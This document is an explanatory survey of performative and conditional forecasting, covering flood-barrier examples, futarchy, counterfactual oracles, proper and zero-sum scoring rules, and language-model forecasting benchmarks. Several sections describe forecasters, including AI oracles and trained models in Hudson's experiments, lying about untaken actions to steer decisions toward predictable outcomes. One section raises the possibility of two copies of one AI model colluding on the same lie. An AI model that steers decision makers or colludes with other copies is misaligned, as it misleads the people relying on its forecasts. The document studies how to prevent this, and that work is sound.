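Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when a correct forecast of this kind is certain to exist. They start with a single forecast that can't be right. Let p be the announced probability of many Covid-19 infections. Policy makers introduce social distancing if p is above one half. In this deliberately simple example, distancing always prevents a wave of infections, and without distancing the wave always comes. The reaction function is therefore

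g(p) = 0 if p > 1/2, and g(p) = 1 otherwise.

Announcing 0.9 makes the true probability 0, and announcing 0.3 makes it 1. No number is correct once announced, however much the forecaster knows.

Suppose the forecaster says the probability that many people will fall ill is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policy makers choose the action with the lower probability, so they introduce distancing and few people fall ill. The forecast for distancing matches what happened, and the forecast for no distancing still describes what would have happened.

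Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that people might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions they won't take. Events can confirm only observational correctness, so it is hard to reward a forecaster for honesty about the other actions.

The Covid forecast works because the announcement makes no difference to infections once it is settled whether there is distancing. In symbols,

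P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that the forecaster announces F. Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. When it holds, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, and announcing it doesn't change it.

A diagram can show whether the property holds. Draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then trace every path between the forecast and the outcome, ignoring which way the arrows point. If knowing the action blocks every path, the action *d-separates* the forecast from the outcome. The town's diagram might contain these paths:

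- Forecast → barrier → flood. Knowing whether the barrier is up blocks this path, because the forecast has no further influence along it.
- Forecast → volunteers → flood. This path bypasses the barrier, so it stays open.
- Forecast → barrier ← wet summer → flood. Two arrows meet at the barrier. The path is blocked until somebody learns whether the barrier is up, and learning it opens the path.

The last and least obvious path arises when the mayor knows something the forecaster doesn't, such as whether the summer was wet. As before, the risk without a barrier is 0.5 after a wet summer and 0.2 after a dry one, wet and dry summers are equally common, and a barrier removes three quarters of the risk. After an alarming forecast, the mayor builds whether the summer was wet or dry, so the flood risk with a barrier averages 0.0875. After a mild forecast, the mayor builds only if the summer was wet,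 so the flood risk with a barrier is 0.125. The right number for "if the town builds" therefore depends on what the forecaster announces, even though the forecast can affect floods only through the barrier.

Assuming there are no hidden common causes like the wet summer, Boeken and colleagues prove that a diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast if and only if the action d-separates the forecast from the outcome. Without d-separation, at least one system that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

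Their proof constructs such a system, and a version of it works for floods. Volunteers read the town's pair of numbers. If either number is 1, they pile up enough sandbags to make a flood impossible, so the risk is 0 with or without a barrier. Otherwise they stay at home and the town floods, so the risk is 1 with or without a barrier. No pair can be correct. Real volunteers react less extremely, and a town with the same diagram may well have a correct forecast. But the diagram can't guarantee one, so the forecaster has to know how strongly people react.

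### Effects that bypass the action

According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), conditional forecasts are appealing because a forecast affects the outcome through the reader's reaction, so fixing the reaction removes the influence. This is true of a town with a barrier and no volunteers, but not of the founder who asks about her startup's chances. "If you keep your business plan" fixes her plan but not her morale or how much her investors put in. Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

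A forecaster can try to close the other paths by adding conditions. In the table, the forecast covers what the volunteers do as well as what the town does.

| | Volunteers stay home | Volunteers turn out |
|---|---|---|
| Flood risk without a barrier | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Flood risk with a barrier | 0.1 | 0.05 |

These four numbers stay correct whatever the forecaster announces. However, the town controls only the barrier. If the volunteers turn out with probability w, building nothing costs 40 − 30w on average and building costs 20 − 5w, so the barrier is worth building unless w is above 0.8. The town therefore needs a forecast of w, which depends on what the volunteers read. This is the original problem again, with the volunteers' turnout in place of the flood, but it is easier because the town only has to know whether w is above or below 0.8.

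Another way to limit these effects is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 study in Germany and Poland that did this because policy changes would hardly affect infections within its forecast horizon. A short horizon protects the forecast's accuracy but does little to help people decide on the policy.

### What counts as an action

A vague description of an action can bring the Covid problem back. Suppose a forecaster gives a single number for the flood risk "if the town builds a barrier". If the number is above 0.2, the council worries and pays for a high barrier, which leaves a risk of 0.1. Otherwise it builds a low one, which leaves a risk of 0.3. No number the forecaster gives can be correct. Separate forecasts for the low barrier and the high one solve the problem, but the number of actions grows quickly as the descriptions become more detailed.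 For example, three heights, four possible starting weeks and two materials make 24 actions.

The description also has to name something the reader can choose to do. In a discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a commenter wanted to know whether the AI safety movement would grow if they wrote the most highly rated Narnia fan fiction. A writer can only choose to try to do that. A flood forecast conditional on "building a barrier that holds" has the same problem. The forecast probability of a flood would be close to zero even for a flimsy barrier, so every barrier would look worth building.

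Even perfect forecasts only help a decision maker compare the actions they cover. Suppose dredging the river costs 5 and lowers the risk to 0.05. Its total cost is then 10, half that of the barrier option, but a town that asks only about the barrier won't find this out. Hudson shows that a decision maker can use competing forecasters to search a large set of actions efficiently, but someone still has to include dredging in that set.

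### Evidence and effect

"The risk if the town builds" can mean the risk in years when we observe that the town has built, or the risk that would result from building. Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the probability of Y after observing A, and P(Y | do(A)) for the probability of Y after making A happen. The two probabilities can differ when there is a reason for the action.

Take the mayor who knows about the weather, and suppose the mayor now builds only after wet summers.

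| Meaning of "if" | Flood risk without a barrier | Flood risk with a barrier | Expected cost without | Expected cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing what the mayor did | 0.2 | 0.125 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Making the town do it every year | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 35 | 18.75 |

Going by the observed risks, the barrier doesn't seem worth its cost, because barriers were built in the dangerous years. The mayor's current policy costs 21.25 a year on average. The town would pay 35 if it followed the observed risks and stopped building, and 18.75 if it followed the effects and always built. The forecasts in both rows are accurate, but only those in the second row are suited to deciding whether to build.

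The same confusion arises in medicine. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But those with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

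### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

Dynomight is mainly arguing against a proposal to make decisions with prediction markets. Traders in such a market buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In a *conditional* market, traders get their money back if a second event, the condition, doesn't happen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a system of government that would compare conditional markets for different policies and adopt the policy with the best predicted results.

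Imagine that Tesla's board runs one market on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk, and another on the price if it keeps him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and would wreck Tesla to hurt him. If the board fires him, the rumour is more likely to be true, so traders expect a lower share price in that case. The markets then forecast a higher price if the board keeps Musk, although firing him would raise the price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point in 2015.

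Conditional prices can favor the worse action even when the market makes the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives matter. Dynomight shows this with a choice between two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and traders put the chance that this result is heads at 59%. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and traders in the other coin get their money back. Suppose traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. Their coin B contracts will pay $1 if it always lands heads, and they will get a refund if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse and coin A will be flipped instead. They can profit and can't lose at any price below $1, so they pay more for coin B even though it is less likely to land heads.

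Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, a forecasting site. The truth about coin B was due to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price soon reached about 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right again by the time the market closed. But Dynomight had already proposed a version in which the bias can last until the close, because nobody knows when the market will close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out.

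The arithmetic shows how large the bias can be. While the truth is still secret, it is equally likely that the close or the revelation will come first. Traders in coin B get a refund only if the revelation comes first and the coin always lands tails. The contract is therefore worth

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74,

and if the market closes early, it picks coin B. That costs little here, because the coins are almost equally good. But the same calculation puts coin B above coin A's 60 cents whenever its chance of always landing heads is above about 43%, so the market could choose a 45% coin over a 60% one.

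As a remedy, Hanson proposes adding "wait and decide later" to the options and opening a new market just before each possible decision, so that traders know no information can arrive between the price and the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that people with inside information should be free to trade, and that what a decision indicates about outcomes differs from its effect on them only if the decision uses information that the prices lack.

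*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this, arguing that the bias survives even if prices alone decide. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders believe that a market would approve such a luxury only in a strong economy, so they expect a strong economy if it is approved and a weak one if it isn't. They bid accordingly, and the bull gets built. A useful rescue package could fail because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

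A commenter on Dynomight's post made a good objection to arguments of this kind. A trader whose own bid tips the market into approval can't treat the approval as evidence of what others know. Dynomight accepts this for a trader who is sure of being the last to bid, but other traders still learn something from the result. The bias is therefore larger when traders know more that the others don't. That is awkward for futarchy, because the main reason to use a market is to pool what different traders know.

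There is little evidence from real decisions. In the 2000s, Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test an odd idea only if it had some hidden merit. But Ford never showed some of these features to customers, which could also explain the result.

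Choosing actions at random would remove the bias, because a coin flip reveals nothing about the economy or the mayor's view of the weather. But if a government flips a coin in only 5% of cases and all bets count, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that 95% of the link between approval and the state of the economy remains. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes counting only the bets in the random cases. The decision maker would choose at random 0.1% of the time. In the other cases, all bets would be cancelled and the decision maker could use the prices freely.

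Rare payouts give traders little reason to do research, so the rewards would have to be about 1,000 times larger. Rare payouts would also make manipulation cheap, because a bad contractor could bid up its own price to win a government contract and would rarely have to pay for the losing bets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* also claims that prices would become evidential again as soon as decision makers acted on them, but this doesn't follow, because the bets count only when a coin flip chose the action.

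### Hiding the answer and taking the action

The random choice can be built into a counterfactual oracle. The oracle gives a number o_a for each action a. If an erasure event hides the answer, a second random device picks an action, with a fixed probability π_a for each one, and the town carries it out. The automatic system then scores only the number for that action. The average reward is

P(E) × Σ π_a × E[S(F, o_a) | E, a],

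where F is the outcome, E is the erasure event and S is a proper scoring rule, as before. Each number appears in only one term of the sum, and the oracle can't change P(E) or π_a. Its best answer for each action is therefore the expected outcome if nobody reads the forecast and the town takes that action. For the town, those answers are 0.4 and 0.1.

This combines the advantages of both ideas. The oracle still has no reason to steer its readers. A random device makes the choice, so neither the town's habits nor the mayor's knowledge of the weather affects the forecasts. The oracle also has no government contract to win, so manipulation is less of a problem than in a market.

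The town has to actually carry out each action. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a counterfactual oracle answer several questions at once by adding up the scores, but a town can't both build a barrier and not build it. Suppose the town wants 100 hidden cases for each of these two actions. A hidden case without a barrier costs 20 more than a year in which the town reads the forecast and builds, while a hidden case with a barrier costs nothing extra. The total extra cost is 2,000, the same as for 100 ordinary erasures in a town that builds nothing by default. With 24 actions, the town would need 2,400 hidden cases. It can give a foolish action a small π_a without changing the oracle's best answer, but the oracle then learns about that action slowly.

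Some actions can't be randomised. Cooper and colleagues recognised that a hospital can't send severely ill patients home at random. Decision makers also can't randomise what other people do. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* gives the example that he might want to know whether Apple would win if it sued him, but only Apple can decide whether to sue.

These forecasts also leave out any effect that reading them has on the outcome other than by changing which action is chosen. The founder would learn her chance of success if she kept her plan and nobody read the forecast. Her actual chance may be lower if reading the forecast discourages her. To include that effect, the oracle would have to learn from cases in which people read its answer. Its answer could then influence its score, which is the problem erasure was meant to solve.

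### Committing first and asking again

A town that can get only no-influence forecasts can change its default and ask for another one. After a forecast of 0.4, it commits to building the barrier and asks again. If nobody reads the second forecast, the town still builds the barrier, so the new baseline is 0.1. Sandbags are no longer worth their cost at that level, so the town doesn't add them.

The commitment only has to bind the town when the second answer stays hidden. The town could therefore ask one question after promising to build if the answer is erased, and another after promising not to. It would get 0.1 and 0.4, and could then choose freely whether to build. But the oracle forecasts what the town would actually do, so these answers depend on the promises being credible. If the oracle assigns an even chance to the town building despite promising not to, its answer to the second question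 is 0.25 instead of 0.4.

A commitment can also be evidence about the conditions that led to it. If only a wet summer leads the mayor to commit to building, the oracle can infer the weather from the commitment and forecast 0.125 instead of 0.0875. The higher forecast is better for deciding whether this year's barrier needs reinforcing, but it is misleading if the town compares it with a forecast from a year when the mayor didn't build. The town can avoid this problem by asking about both plans in the same year or by including the weather in the oracle's input.

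A town that asks for forecasts one step at a time can miss measures that work only in combination. Suppose a pump and a generator cost 5 each and do nothing separately, but together lower the risk from 0.4 to 0.05. Including the expected loss that remains, the pair would cost 15, less than the 20 for the barrier. A town that commits to the pump and asks again still gets a forecast of 0.4, so it drops the pump and never tries the combination. Conditional forecasts for all four combinations would show that the pair works, but the number of combinations doubles with each added measure, reaching 1,024 with ten.

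### Tests of language models

In real life, nobody sees what would have happened under an action that wasn't taken, so researchers have begun to test AI forecasters in games. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations trade, expand and fight. It can alter a saved game and run both the original and the altered version, which shows the outcome of each.

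Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used the same game to test eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which have since had successors. The researchers made eleven kinds of change to saved games, such as altering a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour. They also made placebo changes that should have had little or no effect. Each model forecast quantities such as economic output with and without the change. One of the scores was

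1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

Perfect forecasts would score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Chance events in the game limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39.

Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they were much worse at predicting the size. In the main setting, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3, so their errors were more than 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect. The models revised their forecasts as much after placebo changes as after real ones. In the flood example, this would be like lowering the forecast risk as much for a repainted town hall as for a new barrier.

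Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at predicting the effects of changes, so a strong record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at conditional ones. Better information did help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 when the researchers gave it tools and a manual on how the game works. A strategy game is very different from a flood or an epidemic, but the weakness matters for decisions like the town's. The barrier is worth 10 only if it removes more than 0.1 of the risk, so the town needs to know how much the barrier would reduce the risk, not just that it would.

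*PROPHET* (2025), a forecasting benchmark based on news articles, avoids asking models for effects directly. Citing earlier work, it describes language models as good at observational probabilities but not strong enough to compute the results of interventions. It therefore asks for observational probabilities under different background conditions and combines them with a formula. For the mayor's town, the flood risk from always building would be

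0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0875,

where 0.125 and 0.05 are the risks with a barrier after wet and dry summers. The method works only if the list of conditions includes the ones that matter, such as the weather. It also needs a number for every combination, and this town's records contain no dry year with a barrier.

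## Getting honest forecasts for actions not taken

A town that asks for flood forecasts with and without a barrier can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. If it builds the barrier, nobody learns whether it would have flooded without one. A forecaster can therefore lie about the rejected option without hurting its score, and it may have a reason to, because the lie can determine which option the town rejects.

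*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives the standard example. A decision maker has two actions, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and takes whichever has the higher forecast. Boeken and colleagues work the example out for the squared-error score. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to the first action and scores −0.25 on average. If the forecaster instead gives the first action a 0.2 chance and is honest about the second, the decision maker takes the second action, and the average score rises to −0.25 × 0.75, or about −0.19. The lie halves the chance of success, and nobody can check it because the first action is never taken.

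The lie improves the forecaster's score because it leads to a more predictable outcome, as did the newspaper's announcement that a bank run was certain. The first town is lucky that its barrier also makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose instead that a village floods with probability 0.95 without a barrier and 0.5 with one. If the forecaster claims that the barrier makes no difference, the village doesn't build it. The forecaster then scores −0.05 instead of −0.25, but the village's expected cost rises from 60 to 95.

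In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of dying from 90% to 20%. Death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it, so the forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would make things worse.

Conditional prediction markets have the same flaw, in addition to the bias described in the previous section. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who uses two markets to choose between software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The trader can get A hired by pushing B's price below 70%.

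### What ordinary scoring can't do

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that scores forecasts of good and bad outcomes in the same way) can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the best action and that the forecaster gives an accurate forecast for it. A rule that gives the forecaster a higher score when the outcome is good can guarantee both.

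Even that rule can't reward honesty about an action that the decision maker is certain not to take. Chen and colleagues prove this by imagining two forecasters who disagree only about that action. Any given report earns both the same average score, so the same report is best for both, even though at least one of them would have to be dishonest to give it.

Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result to decision makers who may react to forecasts in other ways. Ordinary scoring can then reward a wrong forecast even for the action taken. Suppose a town's flood risk is 0.5 without a barrier and 0.1 with one, and a regional fund pays for barriers only if the forecast risk with one is 0.07 or lower. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.1, the barrier isn't built and the forecaster scores −0.25. If the forecaster lowers the forecast to 0.07, the barrier is built and the score is about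 −0.09. The theorem holds even when a correct conditional forecast exists. It also covers decision makers who give every action some chance of being chosen, so choosing at random is not enough.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues add a correction to the random choice. The decision maker takes each action a with some probability d_a above zero, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If S_a is the average score of the forecast for action a, the forecaster's average reward is

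Σ d_a × (1/d_a) × S_a = Σ S_a.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. It does best by making every forecast honest, just as it would if the decision maker were going to test them all. The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example.

| How the decision maker chooses and scores | Average score if honest | Average score after running down the better action |
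|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the higher forecast | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Takes it nine times in ten | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Takes it nine times in ten and divides the score by the probability | −0.44 | −0.53 |

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked, but they prepare equally for all of them if any question might be marked and the less likely ones are worth more points.

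The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad. The 2011 paper concedes that this is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who would rather hire the faster developer. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the correction depends on those probabilities.

As with the randomised markets in the previous section, rarer payouts have to be larger, which limits how rarely the decision maker can take a bad action. The lowest probability they can afford is the largest unscaled payment divided by the budget. If the largest payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, every action needs a chance of at least 2%. With the 24 kinds of barrier in the previous section, the 23 other barriers would need a combined chance of at least 46%, so the town could choose the best one at most 54% of the time.

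Boeken and colleagues suggest another correction for decisions that come up often, which takes the penalty for unavoidable uncertainty out of the squared-error score. If n similar towns hear the same forecast p and take the same action, and a share s of them flood, then

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

estimates the forecaster's own error, without that uncertainty. A correct forecast gives zero on average whether the action is predictable or not, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering. The method needs at least two towns for each action taken, and it doesn't punish lies about untaken actions. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest forecaster and the liar would do equally well.

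### Giving the forecaster a stake

A decision maker who doesn't want to choose at random can pay the forecaster a share of the gains. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies a firm that asks an expert for a recommendation and always follows it. An expert who receives a share of the firm's profit does best by recommending the most profitable action.

The firm can also learn how much profit the expert expects by selling shares in the project at a price that rises with each purchase. The expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth. In a simple version, an expert who reports an expected profit of r receives ry − r²/2 when the actual profit is y. If the true expected profit is m, the average payment is

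rm − r²/2,

which is highest at r = m, where it equals m²/2. As long as profits are positive, a more profitable action pays the expert more. If success is worth 1 in Othman and Sandholm's example, honesty about the better action earns 0.125, and steering the firm to the worse one earns at most 0.031.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm can't strictly reward accuracy about anything other than the recommended action's expected profit, such as the variance of that profit. Such a reward would lead the expert to recommend predictable actions over profitable ones. If the outcome is yes or no, the limit doesn't matter, because the expected value reveals the probability. But it does matter for a dam, where the same expected loss could come from frequent small leaks or a rare collapse.

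Boeken and colleagues get around the limit with an extra assumption. Suppose the decision maker knows that the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecaster then receives

payoff + Δ × accuracy score,

where the accuracy score also runs from 0 to 1. Steering the decision maker to a worse action costs the forecaster more than Δ, and better accuracy can add at most Δ. The forecaster therefore leads the decision maker to the best action first, and then gains by giving the right forecast for it.

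In Othman and Sandholm's example, the payoffs differ by 0.25, so Δ, the weight on accuracy, could be 0.2. If the accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecaster earns 0.65 and a lying one earns 0.41. With a weight of 5, the lying forecaster would earn slightly more, 4.31 against 4.25. The method suits choices with a large gap between the options, such as the risky operations and bold marketing campaigns that Boeken and colleagues mention. When two actions are almost equally good, the accuracy payment has to be tiny. The forecaster still has no reason to be accurate about the actions it doesn't recommend.

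Paying by results creates other difficulties when there are several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no expert can be allowed to profit when the project fails, so the firm can't let experts bet against the project, as traders in ordinary markets can. The firm also can't pay experts according to how much they change its plans. Two pieces of news that leave the expert reporting them with the same expectations must earn the same pay on average, even if one overturns the firm's plans and the other changes nothing.

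The decision maker must also define the payoff. A firm can use its profit, but a town would have to put a price on deaths, damage and disruption. Hudson notes that this is often hard, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or can report.

Giving an AI forecaster a stake in the result undermines the reason for building an oracle. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, consider an oracle that picks whichever self-fulfilling forecast is best for humanity. They object that its designers would have to give it the right goals, just as they would for an AI that acts directly, and oracles were supposed to avoid that problem. An oracle with a share in the town's payoff would raise the same problem.

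### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy (2024, published at the AAAI conference in 2025) uses two or more forecasters, who each give a numerical forecast for every action. After the decision maker acts, each forecaster receives its own accuracy score for the chosen action minus the other's score, or minus the average of the others' scores if there are more than two. The method requires neither random choices nor a payoff function.

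A predictable action raises both forecasters' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage by steering the decision maker towards it. Whichever action the decision maker takes, a forecaster can't change its rival's score for that action, so it does best by making its own score as high as possible. When both forecasters are honest, each receives zero.

The decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's example claim that the better action has only a 0.2 chance. The decision maker takes the worse action, and both forecasters receive zero. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the decision maker takes the better action. The honest forecaster scores −0.25 and its rival scores −0.34, so the honest forecaster gains the difference of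 0.09.

Exaggerating also fails, because if one forecaster gives the worse action a 0.6 chance instead of 0.25, the decision maker takes it and an honest rival gains 0.12. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and gets the right forecast for it, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this.

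The payment has to depend on the difference between the scores, not just on who wins. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites work showing that winner-take-all prizes in forecasting contests lead people to exaggerate.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both wanted the town to reject the barrier for a reason unrelated to their scores, they could agree on the same lie and still receive zero. Either could gain by breaking the agreement, but two copies of one AI model might not.

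The forecasters have only a weak reason to be honest about actions that are not taken. A very inaccurate forecast is risky because the rival could overstate how good that action is, just enough to get it chosen, and then win on accuracy. Smaller errors can remain. The decision maker could remove them by always taking an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one, but then a tiny honest disagreement would be enough to get a terrible action chosen.

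Hudson's more practical suggestion is to choose at random among only the actions that the decision maker would find acceptable if they knew the true probabilities. Under some conditions on how the decision maker chooses, this gives the forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions without anyone having to risk a catastrophic one, whereas Chen and colleagues' scheme requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

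Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker usually took the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson let the training process account for how each forecast changed the decision, so that a model could learn to steer the decision.

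The first experiment compared three ways of training a forecaster:

- With ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving.
- In one zero-sum version, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. Accuracy across all actions kept rising, and so did the payoff.
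- In the other, two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed, because training randomly switched off parts of the network. The results were very similar.

The differences between ordinary scoring and both zero-sum versions were statistically significant. A feedback loop seems to explain the damage from ordinary scoring. The worse a model's forecast for an action is, the more it gains by preventing that action, and the weaker its incentive to correct the forecast.

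In a second experiment, Hudson tried to retrain models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive to steer. Competition against an identical copy did no better than removing the incentive. That makes sense because identical copies always get equal scores, so changing the action can't change the difference between them.

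The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasters or first trained the models on historical data. But the competing forecasts came from the same model and were based on almost the same information, so the experiments provide little evidence about competitors with different information.

### Hiding the answer and drawing lots

The erasure design can also remove the oracle's motive to steer the decision maker. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster gained by moving the decision maker to a more predictable action. When a random device picks the action for each hidden answer, as in the previous section, the oracle can't change how often each action counts toward its score. It can raise its score only by making each forecast more accurate, so it does best by giving an honest forecast for every action.

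If the town hides 1% of answers and draws the two actions equally often, understating the better action's prospects now lowers the average reward by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.00045. Chen and colleagues divide by the probabilities of drawing each action, but the town doesn't have to, because the report can't change them. The town can also take the best action whenever it reads the answer.

Learning this way is slow. If the town hides 1% of answers and draws a particular action in 5% of those cases, it scores the forecast for that action once in 2,000 questions on average, so it would need about 200,000 questions to collect 100 scores. The incentive is also weak. An error of 0.3 in that forecast lowers the oracle's score by an average of only 0.000045 per question, so a very small outside interest in the decision could outweigh the incentive.

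Scoring a forecast for a harmful action also requires somebody to take that action. In Hudson's intensive-care example, scoring 100 forecasts for patients without extra care would mean about 70 additional deaths. Hiding answers less often spreads those deaths over more questions but doesn't change the number per scored forecast.

As with any erasure, users must not ask a hidden question again, even in different words. Rubi and Johannes point out that separate oracles can also undermine each other. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other's. If the two forecasts are similar, hiding one changes very little.

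### Rare and irreversible decisions

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes random choice, zero-sum scoring and several other remedies as interchangeable. All of them can remove forecasters' motive to steer the decision, but their drawbacks differ widely when a town makes a decision once and can't undo it, such as whether to build a dam.

Random choice works poorly for high-stakes decisions, whether or not the answers are hidden. No sensible government would build a dangerous dam because a lottery selected it, and a forecaster that knows this has no reason to be honest about the dam. Random choice suits frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, such as which students should get a reminder.

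Giving a human adviser a share of the results is a better choice. It works even if the decision comes up only once, and the town can always follow the advice. Its main weakness is that decades may pass before anyone knows whether building a dam was wise.

Zero-sum scoring seems the most promising for AI forecasters, because it gives them no stake in the dam and doesn't require anyone to take a bad action. But using the more favourable forecast is dangerous if the forecasters know different things. Suppose one puts the chance of a collapse at 1%, the other puts it at 20%, and the town would build only if it were below 5%. Under Hudson's main rule, which uses the more favourable forecast, the town would build. Averaging the forecasts gives 10.5%, so the town wouldn't build. Hudson proves that averaging also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard condition,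 as they do for anyone who minimises expected cost. That proof still assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, so averaging is only a precaution when they know different things.

Developers also can't train an AI forecaster on a single dam, however the town scores the forecasts. They would have to train it on frequent, reversible decisions, where hidden answers and random actions would do little harm, and then rely on it to stay honest about the dam. Hudson's experiments don't test whether honesty carries over in this way.

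## Forecasts that stay true after they are read

A trader who wants to know next month's share price after the whole market has read the forecast can't get it from a separate forecast for each of the trader's own actions, because the trader can't choose how the market reacts. The trader needs a *self-consistent forecast*, a forecast p that is still correct after everyone has read it:

g(p) = p.

For Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company with a baseline of 6, public forecasts of 6 and 7.8 were both too low. A self-consistent forecast has to equal the profit it leads to:

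p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p,

so p = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5. If the forecaster publishes 10.5, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the question back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with authority would change the events it was about. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect in advance. Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.

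Suppose 52% of voters would back a candidate if no forecast were published, but some voters side with the underdog, so each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by half a point. A forecast of 52% would bring the result down to 51%, but a forecast of 51.3% would come true. If voters preferred to join the winning side, and each point raised the candidate's share by half a point, a forecast of 54% would come true.

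Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single probability p, the proof uses the difference g(p) − p. Because g(p) is always between 0 and 1, this difference is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Since it is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point g(p) = p. For forecasts of several quantities, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

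The town that could build a barrier of any height reacted continuously, with g(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p. Its yearly forecasts settled on the self-consistent figure, about 0.267. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out general conditions under which retraining a model on the latest data converges in this way. When the town reacted twice as strongly, the forecasts never settled, although 0.2 would have been self-consistent. A correct forecast can therefore exist even if yearly corrections never reach it.

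The original town, which either builds a standard barrier or doesn't, has no self-consistent forecast. A forecast above 0.2 makes the town build, so it would have to equal 0.1 to be correct. A forecast of 0.2 or below leaves the town unprotected, so it would have to equal 0.4.

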